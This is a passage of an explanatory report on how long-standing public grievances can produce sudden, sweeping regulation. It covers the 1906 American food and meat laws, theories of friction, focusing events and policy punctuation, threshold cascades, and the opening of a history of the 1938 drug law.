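# Accumulated public frustration as a trigger for abrupt technology regulation

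## What it means for public frustration to build up and then bring sudden rules

Some industries draw complaints for decades while legislatures do little, and then a scandal or disaster brings binding rules within months. Political scientists try to explain why the law does not tighten a little each year when many people dislike what an industry does, and why it then tightens so much at once. The question now bears on artificial intelligence. The think tank Brookings predicted in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) that problems with AI would pile up, as they had with cars and television, until the public called for intervention.

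A much older American case shows the pattern. Congress received its first broad food bill in 1879. Twenty-seven years later, on 30 June 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which includes scenes from the Chicago slaughterhouses, had come out as a book about four months before the signing.

### The food laws of 1906

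In the late nineteenth century, Americans in the growing cities ate food made far away by strangers. Historian James Harvey Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes a "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds. Complaints about adulteration (cheapening food with other substances) were common and well documented. The home economist Ellen Richards published a book on it in 1885, the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry began issuing studies in 1887, and an 1890 Senate report blamed modern science for fraud on a new scale.

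The first broad bill came in 1879. Another, in 1881, came from a prize competition funded by a wholesale grocer. An English food analyst won by adapting Britain's 1875 law, and a Connecticut congressman introduced a revised version. Neither bill became law, and dozens more failed after them. The FDA's *Part I*, a history by the agency that grew out of the Bureau of Chemistry, puts the number of bills since 1879 at nearly 100, while EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* gives some 160 by 1906, along with eight limited laws, mostly on imports and exports.

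*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) attributes the bills' failure to producers who each wanted a law that would hurt a rival. Corn and hog farmers backed an 1892 bill against lard cut with cottonseed oil. It passed the Senate, but cottonseed interests stopped it in the House. Two camps of baking-powder makers fought over wording until no phrasing could satisfy both. Dealers in blended whiskey feared that honest labels would reveal their recipes. Makers of patent medicines (branded remedies, often full of alcohol or opiates) also lobbied against the bills, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising.

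Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture from 1883, spent these years building a coalition of state food officials, women's clubs, doctors, journalists and the friendlier businesses. At three national congresses between 1898 and 1900, he tried to get the trades to agree on a bill. From 1902 he fed preservatives to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad", and newspapers covered the experiment enthusiastically. By March 1903 the Hepburn-Hansbrough bill, which Law and Libecap describe as very similar to the eventual law, was before the Senate. In their data, only 32 per cent of senators voted even to consider it.

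Then things moved quickly. In the autumn of 1905 the magazine *Collier's* ran Samuel Hopkins Adams's exposé of patent medicines. In December Roosevelt asked Congress for a food law, and Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho introduced one, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Senate passed it on 21 February 1906. *The Jungle*, already serialized, came out as a book that month, according to the stamp dealer Mystic Stamp. Sinclair had meant to write about the workers, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair* quotes him as saying that he aimed at the public's heart "and by accident I hit it in the stomach". Meat sales fell by half, Young reports. Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and on 4 June he forwarded their findings to Congress and demanded inspection "from the hoof to the can". Both laws reached his desk by the end of the month.

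### Grievance, latent opinion and salience

A *grievance* here is a publicly documented complaint about an industry that many people share. Adulterated food qualifies, although for most of the period the loudest complaints came from competitors, farmers and chemists, and Young says of the 1890s that the broad public "was not yet very much aroused". A grievance need not be accurate. Law and Libecap find that the charges of watered milk and doctored lard were sound, but that there was little evidence that particular foods were killing people.

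The usual answer is that the public before 1906 held what the political scientist V. O. Key in 1961 called *latent opinion*, a view that people hold but do not act on until something draws their attention to it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, adds that such opinions may not show up in polls and that politicians often follow them anyway. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. No poll of the time showed a commitment that deep, but Kennedy may well have been right.

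The idea is useful but a little too easy to confirm. If latent opinion becomes visible only in a public outcry, then any outcry can be taken as proof that the opinion already existed. Complaints therefore have to appear in public documents from before the event that supposedly released the frustration.

*Salience* means how important an issue is to a person, not which side they take. A voter can favour strict food laws for twenty years and never base a vote on them. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) explain in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* that if voters change their minds about an issue but still think it minor, a politician gains little by antagonising the industry. They cite research that found the growth of the far-right vote followed the rising importance of immigration to voters more than any change in what voters wanted. Scholars disagree about how easily salience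 moves. Some hold that an issue's personal importance is rooted in a citizen's self-image and stays stable for years, in which case a single scandal should change it little. Culpepper and colleagues ran survey experiments partly to settle this disagreement.

### What counts as a trigger

A *trigger* is the event that turns attention to a grievance. Political scientists call it a focusing event, a term from John Kingdon's 1984 study of how issues reach the agenda in Washington. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly spreads, or a policymaker's personal experience.

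Thomas Birkland thought this far too broad and in the 1990s cut it down to something researchers could count. On his definition, a focusing event is

- sudden and relatively uncommon;
- harmful, or a sign that greater harm may follow;
- concentrated, in its harms, on a particular place or community of interest;
- known to policymakers and the public at the same time.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is the kind of event Birkland means. Culpepper and colleagues object that Birkland's criteria exclude too much. In 2008, bankers knew the market was sinking well before the public did, and the harm was not limited to one place, yet the crash clearly focused attention on banks. Culpepper and colleagues still require an event to be sudden and rare, but they drop the requirements about place and simultaneous discovery, so their definition includes financial crises, pandemics and corporate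 scandals. They define a scandal as a transgression that is publicly exposed and draws heavy coverage sustained by disapproval.

*The Jungle* fits the wide definition but not the narrow one, because the filth had existed for years and everyone who ate meat was at risk. It may be closest to the part of Kingdon's definition that Birkland wants to discard. Kingdon said a symbol catches on because it captures something people already sense more vaguely, which fairly describes what the novel did for canned beef.

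The wide definition fits this subject better, because technology companies cause scandals more often than disasters such as explosions. But almost every law follows some bad publicity in the year before it, so a historian who looks backwards from the law will almost always find a trigger. Birkland concedes a version of this problem even for disasters. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) refers to "potential" focusing events, because nobody can know how much attention an event will get until its effects have played out. The only protection is to also count the scandals that no new law followed.

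### Windows and policy entrepreneurs

Kingdon explains what happens after a trigger using three "streams" that run more or less independently, as summarised by Signé (2026) in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A *policy window* is the short period in which the three streams meet and a previously blocked law can pass. A *policy entrepreneur* is someone who has a proposal ready and works to get it adopted when a window opens.

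Wiley fits this pattern closely. When the meat scandal made food an emergency, the food and drug bill needed only final bargaining, and Wiley rallied the coalition to press for it one last time. An FDA history credits the law as much to his tenacity as to Sinclair. By contrast, Senator Albert Beveridge wrote the meat bill with the Department of Agriculture only after *The Jungle* appeared, and it became law as a rider to an agricultural spending bill. A bill that has waited for years therefore helps when public alarm creates an opening, but it evidently isn't required.

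Not every scare leads to new rules. During the Spanish-American War, newspapers accused meat packers of sickening the troops with "embalmed beef". Investigators traced some of the trouble to bacteria in the Cuban heat, and neither chamber of Congress passed a broad food bill before the century ended. Signé, drawing on Birkland's earlier work, lists conditions under which an event has more effect: its cause is clear, the public already cares about the field, and organised groups are ready to use it. These conditions help explain the outcome in 1898, when the cause was unclear and Wiley's congresses had barely begun.

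Later scholars have split Kingdon's window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it through the vote. This split fits 1906 well, when the House leadership seemed ready to let the food bill die despite the Senate's approval and a national panic about meat, until Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote. Opponents of a law know that attention fades, and Birkland describes their natural strategy as delaying the decision until alarm gives way to talk of costs. Roosevelt (1906) worried about fading attention too, and warned in *Message Regarding Meatpacking Plants* that without legislation, the gains from the investigation would last "only so long as the memory of the committee's work is fresh".

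### Four claims and a yardstick

The popular version of the thesis is a story about pressure. A 2026 book by Culpepper and Lee opens with *The Jungle* as a case of pent-up public anger that found a way out, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Billionaire Backlash*. The metaphor bundles together four claims, and each can be false while the others are true:

1. The grievance was old.
2. The law had not responded in proportion to it.
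3. A trigger changed that.
4. The rule that resulted was sweeping.

The grievance behind the food and drug law was indisputably old. The claim that the response was disproportionate is somewhat overstated, because nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900. But only half of those laws assigned enforcement to an agency, and none could be enforced against a factory in another state. Political scientists use *friction* to mean the obstacles that hold a government back in this way, such as vetoes, lobbying and limited attention, and *punctuation* to mean the large, sudden change that sometimes follows. Formal models of friction try to explain why it should lead to punctuation.

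The hardest claim to establish is that the trigger caused the new rules. Law and Libecap compared the Senate votes of 1903 and 1906, before and after the *Collier's* exposés, to see which interests in a senator's home state predicted a yes vote. In 1903, senators from states with a large patent-medicine industry were less likely to vote yes, and the strength of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, used as a proxy for organised reformers, made no clear difference. In 1906, the medicine makers' influence had faded and the reformers' had become strong. Law and Libecap conclude that the exposés broke the deadlock.

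That is probably right, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The reformers' coefficient rose from 1.30 to 3.87, but if the two estimates are treated as independent, the rise is only about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the customary two. The votes were also on different questions, since the one in 1903 was about whether to consider a bill at all. Nor does the result show whether an existing opinion became active or magazines created a new one. Law and Libecap acknowledge that the press may have manipulated consumers. *The Jungle* gets too much credit for the Senate vote, which took place in the month the book came out. Its effects on the meat law and on the House were clearer.

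The Food and Drugs Act covered whole industries. It banned adulterated and misbranded goods from interstate trade, with penalties of seizure, fines and jail, and made sellers declare ingredients such as alcohol, heroin and cocaine. But these duties were weaker than they sounded, because the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims of a cure, and the 1912 amendment required proof of intent to defraud.

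To compare cases, this report uses two definitions. A rule is *abrupt* if a government adopts it within a year of its trigger, after at least five years of documented grievance. It is *sweeping* if it puts new, enforceable duties on a whole industry rather than on one firm or practice. Both thresholds are specific to this report and somewhat arbitrary. Birkland looks for an event's effects over two years, so the one-year limit will exclude some laws that a scandal clearly helped bring about.

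Five facts about each later case make it possible to check the claims. For 1906 they are as follows.

| | Food and Drugs Act | Meat Inspection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Years of documented grievance | At least 27, from the bill of 1879 | At least 15, from the butchers' and cattlemen's complaints behind an inspection law of 1891 |
| Earlier failed bills | Nearly 100 (FDA) or some 160 (EBSCO), counting all food and drug bills | None that Young or Law and Libecap describe; narrower laws passed in 1890 and 1891 |
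| Trigger | *Collier's* articles, autumn 1905; then *The Jungle* | *The Jungle*, February 1906 |
| Time from trigger to enactment | Under nine months from the first articles | About four months |
| Who had the text ready | Wiley and allies, with a close precursor before the Senate by 1903 | Nobody; Beveridge and the Department of Agriculture wrote it after the trigger |

Both laws meet the standard, but the meat law is a weaker example of built-up public anger because many of the early complaints about Chicago beef came from local butchers who were losing customers to it.

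## Why pressure can build for years and then force a large change

Congress had been receiving food bills for twenty-seven years when it passed a broad one in 1906. The older theory of policy-making, incrementalism, explains the long wait but not the size of the change that followed. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars such as Charles Lindblom and Aaron Wildavsky argued that officials start from last year's decision and change it a little, because small mistakes are easy to reverse and everyone involved wants to know what to expect. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) keeps the idea that officials start from the status quo and adds an account of what makes them move away from it.

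### How errors pile up

Jones and Baumgartner begin with an ideal official who uses all the available information, such as accident figures, voters' letters and press reports. This official weights each indicator by its relevance and reliability, adds them up, and changes policy in proportion to the total. Real officials have limited time, so they focus on one or two indicators and ignore the rest. That works until the ignored indicators start to matter. Policy then drifts away from what the full set would recommend, and the gap widens every year the neglect continues, a process Jones and Baumgartner call *error accumulation*. Eventually the neglected facts become impossible to ignore, and officials scramble to close the whole gap at once.

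Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse. The photographs mainly changed how much weight officials gave the problem.

Jones and Baumgartner used a small simulation to show the effect of lopsided attention. They measured *kurtosis*, which is higher when a distribution consists of many tiny changes and a few huge ones. It is the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so a few extreme values can dominate it. A normal distribution, or bell curve, scores 3. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. When they added the five with equal weights, the total scored 2.94, almost exactly normal. When they gave one indicator a weight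 of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, it scored 5.65. The simulation includes no lobbying or vetoes, so the increase comes entirely from giving one indicator too much attention.

### Three response functions

Institutions add costs of their own, mainly the cost of getting enough people to agree. Jones and Baumgartner compare three ways in which such costs could affect a government's response. In each equation,

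- R is the response, meaning the change in policy;
- S is the signal, meaning the strength of the information that something is wrong;
- b is the benefit of acting on the information, which sets how much response each unit of signal produces;
- C is the cost of acting.

The first equation, **R = bS**, describes a government without friction. Its graph is a straight line from the origin, so a signal (S) twice as strong brings twice the response (R).

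In the second equation, **R = bS − C**, the government must overcome a fixed amount of resistance, C, before it can act. The line has the same slope but starts further to the right. If b is 1 and C is 4, a signal of 3 brings no response, a signal of 5 brings a response of 1, and a signal of 10 brings a response of 6. Above the threshold, each additional unit of signal still adds the same amount to the response.

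Jones and Baumgartner think the third equation, **R = bS × C**, is the one that fits politics. Its curve is almost flat for weak signals, then bends sharply upward until it passes the frictionless line. They reason that costs depend on what people do. The system's obstacles hold down weak demand for change, but when demand is strong, some people join in because others have, and push for more than the signal warrants.

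The C in bS × C must vary with S, from well below one for weak signals to above one for strong ones, because a fixed C would give a straight line instead of a curve. This makes C more of a multiplier than a cost, so the notation is a little misleading. Jones and Baumgartner concede that they cannot know its exact form, and in their simulations they substitute a cube, R = bS³. With b at 1, a signal of 0.5 brings a response of about 0.13, and a signal of 2 brings a response of 8. They cubed normally distributed signals once to represent limited attention, which raised kurtosis from 3 to 36, and cubed the results again to represent institutions, which raised it to 977.

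The choice of a cube is arbitrary, so those figures have no empirical meaning. The direction of the effect is more general, because other curves that start flat and bend upward also raise kurtosis. But when Jones and Baumgartner used a square root, which has the opposite shape and represents a quick reaction that then levels off, kurtosis fell to 2.5. The model therefore depends on the assumption that governments delay first and overreact later. That assumption seems reasonable for American institutions, which the constitution's framers designed to be slow.

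None of the three equations has a memory. They describe how a government reacts to today's signal, and a signal that it ignores simply vanishes. For pressure to build up, the model needs a way to carry unanswered signals forward, which Jones and Baumgartner added in a simulation that the political scientist James Stimson programmed. It works as follows:

1. Each period brings a random signal, which can be positive (the problem gets worse) or negative (it eases).
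2. The program adds the signal to any backlog from earlier periods.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, the government responds in full.
4. If not, it responds to only a fraction of the signal, and the rest joins the backlog.

Because signals can be negative, a backlog can shrink, so some grievances fade without any law. Over a million periods, a simulated government without friction produced responses with a kurtosis of 3, the same as its signals. Raising the threshold or reducing the partial response increased kurtosis steeply. Even a high-friction run did not fully match real American budgets, which have a taller central peak and fatter tails. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference to limited attention and bandwagons, which the simulation leaves out.

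### A grievance that grows by one unit a year

Suppose a grievance grows by one unit a year. Government A adjusts its rules every year, while Government B does nothing until the backlog reaches ten units, then clears it with a single law.

| Year | A's change in policy | A's backlog at year's end | B's change in policy | B's backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
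| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total after 30 years | 30 | | 30 | |

Both governments end up with the same amount of regulation. B adds it in three laws, and its rules are on average 4.5 units behind the problem at the end of each year. The kurtosis of B's yearly changes is about 8. If B waited until its rules were twenty units behind instead of ten, the kurtosis would be about 18.

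The events of year ten are no worse than those of year three. Anyone who compares B's law with that year's events alone will think the legislature panicked, but the law is in proportion to the whole decade's grievances. Partial measures would delay the law further. If B resolved half of each year's new grievance with a minor rule, the backlog would take twenty years to reach ten units. The narrow food laws that Congress passed before 1906 may have delayed broader regulation of the industry in this way.

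In the example, however, change comes in year ten without a trigger, and real legislatures have no fixed threshold at which they act. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), argue that the threshold moves. It is lower when officials are already working on a related problem and higher when a war or an economic crisis fills the agenda. A scandal could therefore lead to a law either by adding enough public frustration to reach the threshold or by lowering the threshold itself.

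Some evidence suggests that thresholds move. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, 2019) examined social, environmental and morality policy in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013. Economic crises made large policy changes rarer in the areas furthest from the economy, but those that occurred were particularly extreme. A crisis would have roughly this effect if it raised the threshold for changing policy on issues other than the economy.

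### What the statistics of policy change show

Friction is hard to measure directly, so Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, ranked American institutions by how difficult it is to reach a decision in each, then checked whether results changed more abruptly where decisions were more difficult. For example, they calculated how much the number of laws on each of 19 topics rose or fell from one year to the next, and pooled the changes. They did the same for budget categories, hearings, newspaper stories, election swings and share prices, using more than 300,000 underlying observations.

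| Series | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Budget authority (spending that Congress authorises) | 85.29 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 |
| Statutes | 23.81 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 |
| Dow Jones share index | 7.63 |
| Presidential elections | 5.85 |
| Senate elections | 4.52 |
| House elections | 3.67 |
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 |

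Every series has more extreme changes than a bell curve would predict. Budgets are the most extreme case. Baumgartner (2012) finds that the vast majority of yearly changes in about sixty categories of federal spending between 1947 and 2008 lie between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent rise, with a scattering of enormous changes. The broad groups also follow the predicted order, with averages of 72 for two budget series, 23 for the policy process, and 6 for elections, markets and news.

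The expected order does not hold within the groups. Hearings score higher than statutes, even though a statute needs both chambers and the president, while a hearing needs little more than a willing committee. Executive orders score below newspaper coverage. House elections should have scored higher than presidential elections, because voters know less about the candidates, but they have the lowest score of all.

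Jones and colleagues blame the statistic, which a few extreme values can distort. They had already excluded changes above 1,000 per cent for this reason. Their second measure is the slope of a line fitted to the tail of each distribution, where a shallower slope means more large jumps. For policy expansions, it ranks statutes first, followed by executive orders, hearings and news stories, which is much closer to the theory. It also reverses the order of the elections, as predicted. These results are encouraging, but the ranking is not very solid because it changes with the measure.

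The cross-country evidence raises the same doubt. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium using L-kurtosis, a steadier version of kurtosis on which a normal distribution scores about 0.12. None of the 32 is normal, and budgets score much higher than the other series in all three countries, from 0.43 to 0.64. Baumgartner and colleagues also see kurtosis rising from inputs such as elections and news to hearings and laws, but this part of the prediction holds less well. Their American input series average 0.26, the same as their American series for bills, hearings, executive orders and laws. American statutes score 0.25, the same as presidential elections and less than House elections. Denmark and Belgium do show a rise between the two groups, although the Belgian series cover only about ten years.

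Budget jumps look like a general feature of government, since a study of national budgets in seven countries, described by Baumgartner and colleagues, found the same extreme pattern in each. The evidence that law-making changes much more abruptly than voting is weaker. Denmark, with one chamber and disciplined parties, looks strikingly like the United States, with its many vetoes. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that this similarity comes from the limits of human attention, which exist under any constitution.

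Researchers have not settled on a statistic for measuring how far policy change is concentrated in a few periods. *Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory* proposes replacing both versions of kurtosis with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, because it is more precise.

### What the statistics cannot show

These studies establish that policy jumps. They do not establish that public frustration caused the jumps, or even that pressure built up beforehand.

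The first difficulty is that kurtosis ignores the order of events. Government B made three changes of ten units in thirty years. If it had made all three in consecutive years and none in the other twenty-seven, the kurtosis would be the same, but the pattern would not look like pressure building up and then being released. Jones and colleagues mention this problem in a note and say their data do not look like this on inspection.

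The series are also poor measures of regulation. The statute series counts the laws Congress passed on a topic, so a sweeping act counts the same as a technical amendment. The budget series tracks government spending, so it can miss a rule that costs an industry billions but costs the government almost nothing.

Nobody measured the pressure. The argument that governments respond to it in jumps assumes that the problems facing a government, taken together, change in a bell-shaped way, so any abrupt policy changes must come from the government's response. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* shows that this inference holds only if the spread of those changes stays constant over time, and presents a major opinion survey question for which it does not. Suppose the changes in problems follow a bell curve every year, but their standard deviation is five times as large in one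 year out of ten. Even if the government responded in exact proportion to every change, its policy changes would have a kurtosis of about 16, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

Baumgartner and colleagues give a partial answer by comparing institutions in the same country. These institutions face the same problems, so any difference between them must come from the institutions themselves. The comparison works well for budgets but doesn't help much with laws, where the differences are small or depend on the measure.

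Large changes can also come without public anger. Congress made only two very minor adjustments to Social Security between 1939 and 1950, even though presidents asked for reform, commissions recommended it and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Then in 1950 it raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77 per cent. Jones and colleagues use this as an example of friction, and it is a good one, but their account mentions no scandal or public anger. Elections are not an obvious cause of large changes either. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a British study of the speeches in which the monarch reads out the government's plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year.

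American research summarised by Baumgartner and colleagues found that the government's agenda reflects the public's priorities better at the early stages of policy-making than at the later ones. Congress is readier to discuss what worries people than to legislate on it. This supports the idea that friction keeps public concern from becoming law, but it doesn't show whether the blocked concern causes the eventual large change.

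### Crowds with thresholds

Sudden change can also come from imitation, even when no pressure has built up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the simplest case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

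If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold in this crowd differs from the original by only a hundredth of a point, yet an observer who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the original crowd was much angrier. The size of a public backlash is likewise poor evidence of how strongly people felt before it.

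In 1989, the economist Timur Kuran applied a similar idea to revolutions. Under a repressive government, people who hate the regime praise it in public because honesty is dangerous. Each person sees only the others' public behaviour and concludes that the regime is popular. A small event can persuade a few people to speak, which makes it safer for the next few. A government that looked secure can then fall within weeks. The revolution surprises even those who take part, because nobody knew how many others agreed with them.

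Kuran's mechanism requires people to hide their views, so it doesn't apply to a widely acknowledged grievance. Customers of a disliked industry usually risk nothing by complaining, and they have heard everyone else complain too, so a scandal cannot reveal to them that others share their view. Such grievances lack salience, and a scandal would have to make the issue matter more to people.

Thresholds may still operate at two other points. One is when people move from thinking "this is bad" to thinking "the government should do something about it". Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, describe work by Wood and Doan, who found that people are more likely to see a condition as a public problem when they know that many others do. The other is in the legislature, where a member who privately favours a rule may be afraid to oppose a powerful industry alone but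 willing to do so once dozens of colleagues have. Members of Congress fit Kuran's account better than consumers do, because they have something to lose by speaking first.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart also tried to separate friction from imitation, which few studies do. They used more than 10,000 questions that Belgian members of parliament put to ministers and some 180,000 news items from nine outlets, mostly from 1993 to 2000. For each issue, they statistically removed whatever they could predict from friction and imitation, then checked how much of the jumpiness remained. They represented friction by the issue's own recent past and the time since its last burst of attention, and imitation by what rival parties or outlets had just been doing.

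| L-kurtosis (normal is about 0.125) | Parliament | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| After removing friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| After removing imitation | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| After removing both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction explains more of the jumpiness than imitation does, both in parliament and in the media. Once friction is removed, removing imitation as well makes almost no difference in parliament and a slightly larger one in the media. The comparison probably overstates friction's role, because one week's attention can resemble the last for many reasons. The measure of imitation is also flawed. As Walgrave and Vliegenthart point out, a party that hears of an event late appears to be copying others. Even with both factors removed, changes in attention are still far from normally distributed, so much of the jumpiness remains unexplained. The parliamentary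 results may also not apply to legislation, since asking a question in parliament is much easier than passing a law.

The way officials search for a remedy once they have to act may also produce a large change. The draft book chapter *Policy Punctuations* calls this search a sieve, in which officials facing an outside challenge go through the available options one at a time until they find one that meets the demands of the situation. If a scandal makes those demands severe, the mild options fail and officials choose one far from the status quo. This could explain why a law is drastic even when little pressure has built up.

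### Anger at firms

*Anger and Regulation* (Di Tella and Dubra, 2012) presents an economic model of why people resent a company, whereas the models so far treat grievance only as a quantity. In this model, some firms care about their customers and others care only about profit. Customers cannot tell which is which, so they judge by the price. As long as a caring firm might charge that price, they give the firm the benefit of the doubt. Once the price goes higher, they decide that the firm is selfish, and from then on its profits make them angry.

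A customer who buys from a firm that has lost this benefit of the doubt gets a net benefit of

s − x − p − λ(p − c),

where s is what the product is worth to the customer, x is how poorly the firm's version suits that customer, p is the price, c is the firm's cost, and λ is the strength of the anger. For a firm that customers still trust, λ is zero. Anger therefore works like a switch, and a small price rise can set it off if it crosses the line.

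Competition determines how often that happens. When there are many rivals, selfish firms keep prices low to hide their selfishness, because angry customers would buy elsewhere. In a market that is already fairly concentrated, losing more competitors narrows the range of prices at which selfish firms will keep hiding it. The same thing happens when customers suddenly lose their alternatives. Di Tella and Dubra cite a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm.

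Regulation can then raise welfare in three ways. A lower price lets more people buy the product, which is the standard gain from regulating a monopoly. Lower profits make existing customers less angry, so even a fine that leaves prices unchanged can help. People who had refused to buy out of anger also come back.

A monopolist whom customers have recognised as selfish charges a markup over cost of (s − c) / 2(1 + λ). If λ rises from 0 to 1, the markup and profit halve while sales stay the same. The lower price exactly offsets the harm to consumers from their anger, so they are as well off as they would be without it. Resentment therefore restrains the firm to some extent even before any law does.

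Di Tella and Dubra's model does not cover change over time, so anger cannot accumulate in it. It also has no legislature, so they show that regulation could improve welfare, but not that anyone would pass it. They do suggest a history to accompany the model, in which an industry became monopolised, anger arose, "and with it came regulation". They also cite earlier work by Di Tella and MacCulloch, who found that average anger in a society rises when people think businessmen are corrupt and falls when business is heavily regulated.

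The model helps explain why some events work as triggers and others don't. Years of high prices or poor service may leave customers unsure about a company's motives. Evidence that the company knew about these problems and didn't care could suddenly remove that doubt. The model doesn't include this kind of evidence, since its firms reveal their character only through prices, but leaked documents would plausibly have the same effect as a revealing price.

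### The thermostat

Some political scientists doubt that opinion and policy drift apart for long. In the thermostatic model, which Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka developed, the public acts somewhat like a thermostat. Pollsters usually ask whether the government should do more or less, and the answers reflect the difference between the level of policy people prefer and the level the government supplies. When people want more than the government supplies, politicians who want to keep their seats supply more. As they do, the difference shrinks and the public stops asking for more. Wlezien's best-known example is American defence spending, where support for a larger budget fell after the government had raised it.

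If regulation followed the thermostatic model perfectly, there would be no old grievances. Rules would tighten a little each year, as Government A's did, and little would be left to correct when a scandal broke. If a poll showed that most people wanted stricter rules, that majority should soon bring new rules and then fade, whereas in the friction model it can persist for decades without effect.

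The two views conflict less than they seem to. Wlezien and Soroka both co-wrote the seven-country budget study that found the extreme pattern of jumps. Spending on a broad area such as defence can follow public opinion over the years while spending on individual programmes within it changes abruptly. Thermostatic adjustment also depends on people noticing current policy, so it should be least likely for grievances that get little public attention. A government has a regular occasion to adjust spending because it must pass a budget every year, but nothing obliges it to reopen the rules for an industry.

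### What would tell the models apart

Each model implies something different about the years before a law, the trigger and the aftermath.

| Model | Before the law | At the trigger | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction with a backlog | Complaints and failed bills mount up; most people already favour rules | A modest event is enough; legislators change more than opinion does | Longer waits bring larger laws |
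| Threshold cascade | No long record is necessary | Support spreads fast as people copy one another | The size of the law has little to do with the wait |
| Hidden preferences | Anonymous answers are more hostile than public ones | The two converge | People say they had always felt this way |
| Di Tella and Dubra | Few competitors; customers who cannot leave | News about motives or profits, more than about harm | Anger falls after a fine, even at the same price |
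| Thermostat | Rules tighten in small steps as demand rises | No trigger is necessary | Demand for further rules falls |

Polls are the most practical test, if they measure support for stricter rules separately from how much people care about the issue. Friction and salience explain the case well if a steady majority had favoured stricter rules for years and the scandal only made the issue more important to people. If the scandal created the majority, pressure had not been building beforehand, and the episode looks more like persuasion or a cascade. Polls taken only after the scandal cannot distinguish these explanations, because both would produce a large and angry majority.

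Only the backlog model clearly predicts that longer waits lead to larger laws, so checking for this link is a sharper test. Distributions of policy change cannot test this because they leave out timing. The test requires case histories that record how long each grievance lasted and how far any resulting rule went. These must include grievances that faded away, which the model also allows.

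## Drugs, cars, telemarketing and banks: grievances that ended in sweeping laws

Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow tragedies and scandals. In this account, a dramatic event shows people what an unrestrained market can do, the public protests, and politicians write rules. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, describe it as an alternative to capture theory, the view that industries get the rules they want. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the idea is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined". They add that some large programmes, such as the 1990 American scheme against acid rain, came without any crisis.

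Carpenter and Sin studied the American drug law of 1938. It is a good first case because a participant left a detailed record of what Congress did before and after the tragedy.

### The drug law of 1938

According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), Harvey Wiley expected violators of the 1906 food and drug law to change their ways once government chemists had found the violations and explained them, but many did not. A product called "Banbar", made from horsetail weed, was sold to diabetics as a substitute for insulin. The government prosecuted its maker and lost. The law did not cover cosmetics.

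Officials and specialists complained about these gaps for years, but successive administrations ignored them. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the new bill, dates wider awareness to two best-sellers about consumer fraud, *Your Money's Worth* in 1927 and *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* in 1933. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, started work on the bill in 1933 with President Franklin Roosevelt's approval. Most of the drafters were Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials and government lawyers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

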